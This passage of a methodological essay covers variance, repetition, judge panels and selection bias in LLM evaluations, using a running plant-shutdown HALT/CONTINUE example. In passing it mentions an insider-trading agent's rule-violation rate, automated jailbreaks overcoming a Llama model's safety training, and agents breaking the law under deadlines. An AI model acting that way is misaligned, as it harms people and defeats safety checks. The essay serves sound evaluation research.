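| 1,000 | 10, one per scenario | 1 | 0.024 |

With one template, even an unlimited number of scenarios leaves a standard error of 0.063. The last design randomly assigns 100 scenarios to each template, which varies the wording without adding runs. But no scenario appears under two templates, so the researcher can't tell which scenarios are sensitive to wording.

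N has to be the number of independent scenarios. If a researcher writes ten plots and makes ten small variations of each, the hundred scenarios may carry little more information than the ten plots. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within such groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

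### Fixed and random templates

The error bar should include the between-template term only if the claim extends beyond the template tested. If a plant's operator has already chosen template A, no other wording matters, so the term drops out and 1,000 runs estimate P(HALT) under A with a standard error of 0.005. If the researcher wants to say how the model responds to an abnormal pressure reading in general, template A is one random draw from many possible wordings, and the standard error from the same 1,000 runs is 0.18.

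Scenarios can also be treated as fixed or random. The second design in the table has 100 scenarios, one template and ten runs of each scenario. Its standard error is 0.009 for these scenarios under this template, 0.027 for new scenarios under the same template, and 0.069 for new scenarios under any template. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "±0.02" can't tell whether it applies to new scenarios or other templates.

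Zhou and Wen gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two templates, and calculated intervals by pooling the runs as if they were independent. The typical interval was half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems.

Treating templates as random makes sense only if they resemble a random draw from the wordings of interest. An estimate of B from three paraphrases of one sentence will be too low if users phrase the question in much more varied ways. Asking the model to reason before it decides changes its reasoning strategy, so the effect of a template that does this should be reported separately from the variance among wordings.

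### What repetition can buy

Zhou and Wen call the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score its ceiling. With one template, it is the variance with a single run of each scenario divided by the variance with unlimited runs:

ceiling = (S + W)/S = 1 + W/S

In Miller's example the ceiling is 3. Zhou and Wen measured far lower values, with a median of 1.34 and a range from 1.05 to 1.71, after excluding two models with inconsistent settings. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by no more than about 23% for any model. Repetition had little variation to remove because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs.

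These values come from programming problems at a temperature of 0.3, and ambiguous moral scenarios could have a much higher ceiling. If a model halts in about half its runs of every scenario, W is close to 0.25 and S is close to zero, so repetition could remove nearly all the variance.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, show how much the benefit varies. Their hierarchical model has two levels: each benchmark question has a probability of a right answer, drawn from an unknown distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each answer is then right with that probability. With n questions and k answers to each, the variance of the average score is

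(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

The first term is the within-prompt part, which shrinks toward zero as the number of answers, k, grows. The second, which Zhang and colleagues call between-prompt variance, does not depend on k. They use "prompt" to mean a question, so this term measures variation between scenarios, not templates.

In one study, researchers collected 50 answers per question from four open models at a temperature of 0.7. Their published scores imply that using 50 answers per question instead of one halved the standard error for Ministral 8B on a test of multi-step reasoning, but reduced it by only about 8% for Llama 3.1 70B on a broad knowledge test.

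Zhang and colleagues also cite large gaps between the best and worst single runs as evidence that one answer per question is unreliable. The largest gap was 18.6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions. Sampling noise alone would produce a gap of only about 3 points among 50 runs of that many questions, so something else, perhaps a faulty run, probably caused most of the gap.

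Indeed, the job-search company, expresses the same limit in terms of interval width. Let ρ be the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between scenarios, S/(S + W). With k runs per scenario, the interval's width relative to a single run is

√((1 + (k−1)ρ)/k)

which approaches √ρ as k grows.

| Share of variance between scenarios (ρ) | 3 runs | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
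| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.33 (Miller's example) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 (Zhou and Wen's median) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Engineers at Indeed suggest starting with three or five runs of each scenario. To calculate a confidence interval for accuracy, they draw scenarios at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each scenario drawn, recompute the average, and repeat this thousands of times. In a simulation with 200 scenarios and five runs of each, 95% intervals built this way contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. When they first combined each scenario's runs by majority vote, the intervals never contained it, because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single run.

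The best number of runs also depends on costs. If only the runs cost money, one run of each scenario gives the most precise average. But someone has to write and check each scenario, and Zhou and Wen derive the best number of repeats from the ratio of the two costs:

R* = √((W/S) × (cost of a new scenario / cost of a run))

On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be optimal if a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. The formula also works for templates, with B in place of S. In the plant example, W/B is 4.6, so if writing and checking a template costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per template is about 21. Ten templates with 21 runs each give a standard error of 0.061, compared with 0.057 for ten templates with 100 runs each.

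A pilot needs at least two runs per prompt, even when repetition adds little precision, because a single run can't separate W from S. Zhou and Wen recommend two or three.

### Choosing the number of templates

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to decide how many prompt variants a benchmark needs. They call an evaluation reliable if its results are unlikely to differ by more than a chosen margin from the results over all variants that preserve the meaning. This must hold for both the average score and its variance across variants. The method has four steps:

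1. Choose the margin and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01 and 10%.
2. Define the set of possible variants, for example by listing alternative instructions, answer formats and orders of solved examples.
3. Run a reference model on a large number of variants, such as 100. Draw many random subsets of each size, and find the smallest size at which the subsets' results stay within the margin of the results for all 100.
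4. Draw that many variants at random, run every model on them, and report the distribution of scores as well as the average.

The required number differed across benchmarks and models. A cheaper model may be good enough for the third step, since Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. That comparison covers only one model family.

In the third step, Lior and colleagues compare the subsets with the full set they came from, so the error has to reach zero when the subset includes everything, as with Schulte and colleagues' subsets of ten runs. This matters little if the answer is 10 variants out of 100, but when templates differ a great deal, it hides how many are needed. With a between-template standard deviation of 0.175, as in the plant example, estimating the average to within 0.01 would take nearly 1,200 templates. The procedure would give about 93, because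 it can't return more than 100. A margin of 0.05 is more realistic for a case like this and would take about 48 templates.

(These calculations use a 5% chance of exceeding the margin. The definition in *ReliableEval* allows 10%, but the rule for choosing the subset size is stricter.)

A small sample of templates also gives a poor estimate of the between-template variance, so the confidence interval must be wider. The average of A, B and C has a standard error of 0.10, and with three templates the 95% interval is ±4.3 standard errors instead of ±1.96, or ±0.43. Ten templates with the same spread and 100 runs each would give ±0.13. Three templates can therefore be enough to show that wording matters, but are too few to establish a model's general probability of halting.

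### Judges in Messing's study

When another model labels the responses, judges also add variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) combines all these sources of variance in a framework called Total Evaluation Error. The main safety experiment used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Four models answered each prompt once, which left 141 responses after Messing dropped three refusals. Three judge models labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of its instructions at three temperatures and ran each combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judge calls.

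The judges found 94% of responses safe. The table divides the variance of the average safety score by source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Responses within a hazard category differ in safety | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
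| One wording produces stricter labels across all judges | under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls give different labels | under 0.5% |

Temperature also had a negligible overall effect, and several small components make up the rest.

An earlier version of the study attributed 44% to disagreement about particular responses. The two figures are nearly equal by coincidence, because the earlier one is a share of the variation among individual labels. Disagreements about particular responses partly cancel out over 141 responses, but a judge's overall strictness shifts the whole average. With M judges and L wordings of their instructions, the judges contribute

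J/M + D/(NM) + Q/(LM)

J is the variance in judges' overall strictness, D is the variance from their disagreement about particular responses, and Q is the variance from their different reactions to wording. Only D shrinks as the number of responses, N, grows. Combining the two versions' figures suggests that J accounts for about 1% of the variation among individual labels, even though it is the largest part of the uncertainty in the average.

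The small overall effect of wording is also misleading, because different wordings moved different judges in different directions and these shifts mostly cancelled across the panel. With one judge and one wording, nothing cancels, and the published shares imply that the 12.4% component would become the largest source of variance. These estimates are rough because they come from only three judges and five wordings.

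Messing used the variance components to compare 360 designs. The baseline was one judge, one wording and one call for each of the 141 responses. Three judges with three wordings each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the baseline cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions with the same three judges would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. Most of the gain comes from adding judges. By the variance formula, three judges with one wording would reduce the standard error by almost 40% at three times the baseline cost, while one judge with three wordings would reduce it by a little under 20%. For the baseline cost, using fewer responses and more judges would lower the standard error by 9%.

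Intervals that leave out these sources become less reliable as the data grow. In a separate experiment on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing calculated 95% intervals using one judge and one wording. They performed reasonably with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording. The corrected intervals contained it at least 95% of the time. The target was the average over the same judges and wordings, so these percentages measure consistency with the panel, not accuracy. Averaging over judges and wordings also improved accuracy, raising agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer on a scale.

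More capable judges may not remove the disagreement. In the earlier version, Messing had nine judges label 24 responses. Disagreement about particular responses accounted for 61% of the variance among three leading commercial models, compared with 24% for the original panel and 28% for three models with downloadable weights. Because these figures are shares of each group's variance, part of the increase could come from a drop in other kinds of variation.

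If the model must end its response with HALT or CONTINUE, a simple rule can extract the decision from the last word, so no judge is needed. The money for judges is then better spent on scenarios and templates.

### Why wording mattered so little

Messing's figure of under 0.5% measures the effect of varying the judges' instructions, after the four models had already answered each request under one fixed wording. It is therefore compatible with the large effects other studies found when they varied the prompt given to the model, such as the insider-trading agent whose violation rate changed by 45 percentage points with the name of the company. In the plant example, Messing's design is like saving the model's answers under template A and giving three judges five versions of their instructions. Relabelling those answers, however many times, would not show the researcher that the model halts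 less often under template C.

The wordings were also very similar. A model wrote most of them as paraphrases of one instruction, and all kept the same rubric, answer format and amount of reasoning. Messing acknowledges that such paraphrases may differ less than instructions that different researchers would write.

Another of Messing's experiments did vary the prompts given to the models under test, using 200 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU. Across four wordings, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ended before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, so a single faulty template can account for most of the variance.

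The results of this experiment match Hua and colleagues' results on factual questions. For refusals, moral dilemmas and agents under pressure, researchers have to measure the variance between templates on the task itself.

### Planning from a pilot

Psychologists long ago developed generalizability theory, which uses estimated variance components to plan studies with human raters. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* applies it to AI. Researchers first run a pilot, called the generalizability study, in which they vary every factor of interest and estimate how much each contributes to the variance. In the decision study, they then put those estimates into the variance formula to compare possible designs.

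Messing's earlier version suggests a pilot with one judge and at least 30 scenarios, each run five times in each of three wordings, for a minimum of 450 calls. Such a pilot can't detect differences between judges, which were the largest source of variance in the safety experiment. Having two more judges label the same saved responses would make these differences measurable without rerunning the model under test.

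Messing tested how well a small pilot predicts the full result by using 30 of the 150 items from a study of political ideology. When judges compared pairs of answers, the predicted variance was within 6% of the full study's. When judges rated answers on a scale, the predicted variance was about 25% too low. In both cases, the pilot and the full study had the same largest source of variance. This is a lenient test, because the 30 items were part of the full data.

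Messing also compared three ways of spending the same budget on the MMLU questions. A design based on the pilot added questions first, and added wordings only after it had used all 200 questions. Asking each question three times under one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that design's. Asking each question once under one wording worked well until the questions ran out. Beyond that point a larger budget brought no improvement, and at larger budgets the pilot-based design had about half the error of this single-wording design.

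Comparing two models takes a smaller budget if both face the same scenarios under the same templates. The researcher then calculates the standard error of the per-scenario differences. In an example from Miller, the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, so pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller gives the reduction as a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.) Template effects also cancel if they are the same for both models. A second plant model that halts with probability 0.90, 0.73 and 0.55 under A, B and C is 7 percentage points below the first under every template, so one template is enough to measure the gap.

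Template effects that differ between models do not cancel when the models are compared. For a coding agent, the closest thing to a template is the harness, the software that supplies its system message and tools and runs its steps. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, and estimated that changing the harness shifted the models' scores relative to one another with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The published intervals, which reflected only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, but none were separated when the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness.

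## How calibration choices bias the result, and a procedure that limits the bias

A confidence interval that accounts for differences between templates and judges is valid only if the researcher did not choose the templates and judges by looking at the results. In prompt calibration, researchers usually make this choice based on results, and the configuration that does best in a pilot tends to differ from the others in predictable ways.

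### Choosing the steadiest template

The within-prompt variance p(1−p) is smallest when p is near 0 or 1, so choosing a prompt for steady decisions favours prompts with extreme probabilities. In the plant example, this method selects template A, and the reported halting probability is 0.97, while the average over the three templates is 0.80.

The bias grows with the number of templates. Suppose that a model's probability of halting could be anything between 0 and 1 depending on the wording, with every value equally likely, so that it averages 0.5. If a researcher tries K templates and keeps the steadiest, the more common choice under that template has an expected probability of

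1 − 1/(2(K+1))

The expected share of runs that give the same decision is 0.75 for a single template, 0.875 for the steadiest of three and 0.95 for the steadiest of nine. After trying nine wordings, the researcher would therefore report that the model makes the same decision 95% of the time, even though its decisions are evenly split across wordings. Chance would determine whether the reported decision was HALT or CONTINUE.

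Removing unstable scenarios has a similar effect. If a model halts 98% of the time in 70 scenarios and 50% of the time in another 30, its average halt rate is about 84%. A researcher who drops the 30 because the model's answers keep changing will report 98%. In both cases, a low flip rate in the main experiment results partly from the selection, so it is poor evidence that the model is stable in general.

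### Reporting the best of several configurations

A researcher who tries K configurations and reports the highest score will on average overstate the typical score by

inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score across configurations, and the first factor is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws. This factor is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

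The spread σ includes sampling noise, so the score can be inflated even when the configurations do not differ. If ten templates all have a halting probability of 0.80 and each receives 20 runs, the template with the highest observed halting rate will show HALT in about 93% of its runs on average. In a fresh set of runs, its average rate will return to about 80%.

In an earlier version of the study of judges and wordings described above, Messing simulated a developer who scores a model under ten configurations and publishes the best result. With variances taken from a task in which models rated political ideology from 1 to 5, the published score was 0.26 points too high on average. Differences in strictness between judges accounted for 73% of the variance that the developer could exploit, so averaging over more judges was the best protection:

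| Design behind each score | Reduction in the inflation |
|---|---|
| One judge, eight wordings | 12% |
| Three judges, one wording | 30% |
| Three judges, five wordings | 46% |

With variances from the safety experiment, the formula gives an inflation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges in that experiment marked 94% of responses as safe, so adding 0.06 would bring the score to the maximum. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which becomes unrealistic that close to the limit. The plant example has the same problem. For three templates with a standard deviation of 0.175, the formula gives an inflation of 0.15, close to the actual 0.17. For ten such templates, it gives 0.27, which would put the halting probability above 1.

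Messing also cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest score. By the formula, the gain from picking the best of 27 is about 30% larger than from picking the best of ten (Messing gives 40%). But variants can differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may have been genuine.

Even a small search over defensible choices can produce widely different results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured how often one automated attack overcame the safety training of a small Llama model under five reasonable set-ups. The set-ups differed in numerical precision, in the characters the attack could use, or in the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Someone promoting the attack could publish the highest rate and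 someone defending the model the lowest, and both would be real results.

Researchers who calibrate for stability usually select a configuration by one measure and report another. If the two measures are jointly normal, the expected bias is the inflation above multiplied by their correlation across configurations. For templates A, B and C, the correlation between low variance and a high halting probability is 0.99, so choosing the steadiest template effectively means choosing the one that halts most. The correlation is high whenever all the templates usually produce the same decision, but it could be close to zero if some mostly produced HALT and others mostly CONTINUE.

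### Configurations that reverse a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of configuration leads to a wrong scientific conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature zero, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

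The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each regression once with human labels and once with the labels from each configuration. A configuration led to a wrong conclusion if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

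Conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so a researcher who never reported a difference would also have a 50% error rate. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when the result was close to the significance threshold, so many of the wrong conclusions were borderline results that crossed it.

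Baumann and colleagues also tested how much someone could distort results by searching for a convenient configuration. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one configuration produced a false one. Where a real difference existed, someone could hide it in 98.1% of cases and produce a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

With 18 models and at least five prompts, each task had 90 or more configurations. If each configuration had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 99% of the hypotheses with no real difference would produce at least one false positive, so the 94.4% mainly reflects the number of configurations searched. The reversals are more troubling because chance alone would seldom produce a significant result in the wrong direction.

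The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error risk, compared with 21% for the characteristics of the task. Writing prompts carefully therefore did little to prevent errors, although changing the prompt could still alter an individual conclusion. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and models would probably have done worse on those.

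A safety experiment has the same weakness when a model labels the responses. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a deadline makes an agent break the law more often, and tries ten combinations of judge model and instructions, testing each at the 5% level. If the combinations' errors were independent, the researcher would have a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

### Testing on the pilot scenarios

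If the researcher reuses the pilot's runs as the final result, the estimate keeps all the random variation that helped the chosen template get selected. With ten runs each of templates A, B and C, there is a 77% chance that at least one template gives the same decision every time. The researcher would then select that template and report a halting probability of 1 (or, very rarely, 0), although no template halts more than 97% of the time.

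Fresh runs on the same scenarios remove the sampling noise, but a template may also happen to suit those scenarios. In the earlier budget example, the interaction variance between scenarios and templates was 0.016. With five pilot scenarios, this alone gives a template's average a standard deviation of √(0.016/5) = 0.057, and the best of ten templates would look about 0.09 better than it is. Testing the chosen template on new scenarios removes this error as well.

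Testing on held-out scenarios cannot correct for an unrepresentative template. If template A makes the model halt more often in every scenario, it will do so in the held-out ones too, and the researcher will get a precise, reproducible estimate of about 0.97. That estimate is correct for template A but too high for the average halt rate across wordings.

*Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that improves an application one change at a time and uses held-out examples to detect overfitting. Held-out examples protect against overfitting only if the researcher doesn't use them to make further choices. A researcher who tests five templates on the held-out scenarios and keeps the best is using those scenarios as a second pilot. Variations of one plot should also be either all in the pilot or all held out, since a template that suits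 one version will probably suit the others.

Martin also warns against choosing test cases because a current model fails them. The results may then reflect that model's weaknesses more than the difficulty of the task. The same applies when a researcher keeps scenarios because they produced interesting decisions in the pilot.

This kind of selection is hard to detect when researchers don't document how they chose their subset of prompts. Beyer and colleagues found safety studies that used as few as 40 prompts from a larger collection, often with little explanation of the choice. They recommend that creators of new datasets define small development and test sets in advance, which would also make results from different studies comparable.

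### Dropped answers and combined runs

Excluding unclear answers can make a template look both safer and steadier. The table shows 100 invented runs under each of two templates.

| | Template D | Template E |
|---|---|---|
| HALT | 50 | 75 |
| CONTINUE | 10 | 25 |
| Refusal or unclear | 40 | 0 |
| HALT share without unclear answers | 83% | 75% |
| Variance without unclear answers | 0.14 | 0.19 |

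Template D scores best on both measures, but the model clearly halted in only half of its runs. Depending on what the 40 unclear answers meant, the true share of HALT decisions could be from 50% to 90%. Reporting this range shows how much the result depends on excluding the unclear answers. If the answers go to a control system that shuts down the plant only when it receives the word HALT, the unclear ones leave the plant running, and the researcher should count them as CONTINUE.

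The size of the problem depends on how many answers are missing. In Messing's safety experiment, the safe rate would be 94% if the three dropped refusals were all counted as safe and 92% if they were all counted as unsafe, so excluding them hardly matters. In Himmelreich's trolley data, however, leaving out unclear answers tripled GPT-4o's share of Yes answers. Runs that crash, time out or reach the token limit need the same treatment, because a model that deliberates longer on difficult cases will lose more of those cases.

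Combining several runs into one result also changes the quantity being measured. The table shows how often the plant model would continue under four ways of combining five runs into a decision or a score.

| Rule | Template A | Template C |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 3% | 38% |
| Majority of five | 0.03% | 28% |
| CONTINUE in at least one of five | 14% | 91% |
| CONTINUE in all five | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

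All of these figures describe the same model. The "at least one" rule suits settings where an attacker can keep trying. Beyer and colleagues criticize comparisons that mix success rates for one attempt with rates for many. Reporting a vote as if it were a single run is a similar mistake.

### When calibration is legitimate

Calibration can still be appropriate. If the plant's operator will use template A, then 0.97 is the right answer, even if the operator picked that template because it was the steadiest, since the choice is then part of designing the product. The estimate should still come from held-out scenarios. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also recommends matching the test to actual use, advising evaluators not to test a model through its API if they want to measure risk in a consumer chatbot.

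Calibration can also remove real ambiguity from a prompt. Martin observes that high variance between runs often comes from an unclear task or from a grader that gives different verdicts on identical output. He proposes that two experts should be able to reach the same verdict on a good task. For example, a model might read the blank log-entry field in template C as a request to guess what the operator did, when the researcher wanted to know what the operator should do. In that case, rewriting the field would make the measurement more accurate, even if the variance rose.

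Almost any unstable template can look ambiguous in hindsight, so a judgment that one is ambiguous is more credible if the reviewers have not seen the halting rates and apply the same test to the stable templates. Martin's standard also does not suit moral dilemmas on which experts disagree, because removing every such scenario would leave only the easy ones.

A third defence of searching for a template is that some researchers want the worst case. A single template that leads the model to break the law is enough to show that the behavior can occur, and a search is the quickest way to find one. But the search exaggerates how often that template produces the behavior. If ten templates all lead to CONTINUE 20% of the time and each gets 20 runs, the highest observed rate will be about 34% on average. The researcher should therefore run the worst template again on new scenarios, and should not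 present its rate as typical.

### A calibration procedure with a worked budget

Suppose a researcher has 180 independent plant scenarios and can afford 2,000 runs. The following procedure limits the biases described above.

1. **State the target quantity.** Here it is the probability that a dated version of the model, at a temperature of 1 and in a single run, ends in HALT when an instrument shows an abnormal reading. The researcher wants the average over new scenarios and reasonable wordings. The definition should also cover the form of the answer. Batalis points out that picking the capital of Laos from four options is different evidence from naming it unaided. Likewise, writing HALT is different evidence from operating a shutdown tool.
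2. **Fix the selection rule.** The researcher writes ten templates, randomly assigns 30 scenarios to the pilot and holds out the other 150. The rule drops a template if a reviewer finds that it asks a different question, or if more than three of its 60 pilot answers are unclear. It keeps all the others, whatever their halting rates or variances. The researcher records the rule publicly before the first run.
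3. **Run the pilot.** Each scenario appears twice under each template, for 600 runs. People label about 100 of the responses to check the judge, and a second judge labels all of them. The researcher uses the results to estimate the variance components and to confirm that the planned main measurement will be precise enough.
4. **Freeze the configuration.** Suppose two templates fail the rule. The researcher records the remaining eight, along with the model version, sampling settings, token limit, judge, treatment of unclear answers and number of runs. If a fault in the judge appears later, the researcher can relabel all the saved responses and report both sets of results.
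5. **Measure on the held-out scenarios.** Each of the 150 scenarios appears once under each of the eight templates, in random order.
6. **Report every configuration tried.** This includes the pilot results for the two rejected templates and the reasons for dropping them, as well as any models or reasoning strategies that the researcher tested and abandoned.

| Stage | Scenarios | Templates | Runs of each combination | Total runs |
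|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 10 | 2 | 600 |
| Main measurement | 150 | 8 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Check for model changes | 10 | 1 | 10 at the start, 10 at the end | 200 |

The rule on unclear answers works reasonably well with 60 runs if such answers are spread evenly over the scenarios. It would wrongly drop a template with a true rate of 2% about 3% of the time, and correctly drop one with a true rate of 15% about 99% of the time. The pilot's 600 runs also exceed the 450 calls that Messing suggests for usable estimates of the variance components. About 180 calls would be enough just to find the largest component.

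With the variance components from the earlier budget example, the main measurement has a standard error of 0.030:

√(0.050/150 + 0.004/8 + 0.016/1,200 + 0.090/1,200) = 0.030

If the researcher had instead kept only the steadiest of the ten templates and run each held-out scenario eight times under it, the runs would have taken the same compute. But the standard error for the average over wordings would be 0.067 even if the template had been chosen at random. If the steadiest template was also the one that halted most, selecting it could add a bias of up to 1.54 × √0.004, or about 0.10. The reported probability would then be about 0.90 instead of 0.80, and no interval calculated from the main runs would show the difference.

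If the researcher uses the pilot to pick the template with the lowest halting rate, the main measurement also provides 150 fresh runs under that template, enough to estimate its halting rate with a standard error of about 0.03. The 200 runs at the start and end give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the model that shifts its halting rate by 12 percentage points. Smaller changes could go undetected, but they would affect all eight templates about equally because the runs are in random order.

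Some experiments can use only one template, perhaps because each run is a long agentic task. Researchers can then choose the template whose halting rate is closest to the average of all the candidates in each pilot scenario, and use stability only to break ties. In the plant example, this selects template B, which needs more runs than A.

Recording the rule in advance keeps researchers from searching for a convenient result, but it does not make the chosen configuration accurate. Baumann and colleagues found a 31% error rate for a configuration picked at random by an honest researcher, and registering that choice beforehand would not lower the risk. They recommend registering configurations and reporting all the combinations tested. They also found that conclusions from 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model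 labels without correction. The small human-labeled samples missed more real differences, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether a false positive or a missed difference would do more harm.

### Comparison with Anthropic's guidance

In its November 2026 guidance on safety evaluations, Anthropic explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on evaluations someone built, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Recalibrating between models can bias the comparison. If a developer reports the old plant model's average over three templates and the new model's best result, the new model will appear to halt 17 percentage points more often even if it is unchanged. The developer can avoid this by freezing the configuration for both models or by repeating the whole procedure for both.

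Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, written for applicants to a research grant program, gives more specific advice. Several of its recommendations match the procedure above:

- define what counts as a pass and a fail
- check the graders against human experts and publish the level of agreement
- use a different model for grading from the one under test
- count both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal as failures

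The last point limits the bias from a template that makes a model steadier by making it refuse everything.

The two approaches differ on prompt wording. The wellbeing guidance recommends averaging several attempts and avoiding small changes to the prompt or format, which makes results easier to reproduce. It also lists scores that shift with superficial prompt changes as a common defect. An evaluator can discover that defect only by changing the prompt, so avoiding small changes makes sense for the main measurement but not for the pilot. The guidance includes no instruction to hold out scenarios or list rejected configurations.

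It also suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn evaluations and 100 for complex conversations. In the worked example, running 1,000 held-out scenarios once each, divided evenly among the eight templates, would lower the standard error only from 0.030 to 0.026. Differences between templates would then account for most of the remaining variance. The larger set would still be valuable if it covered kinds of plant failure that the 150 scenarios left out, because the standard error doesn't measure the effect of missing cases.
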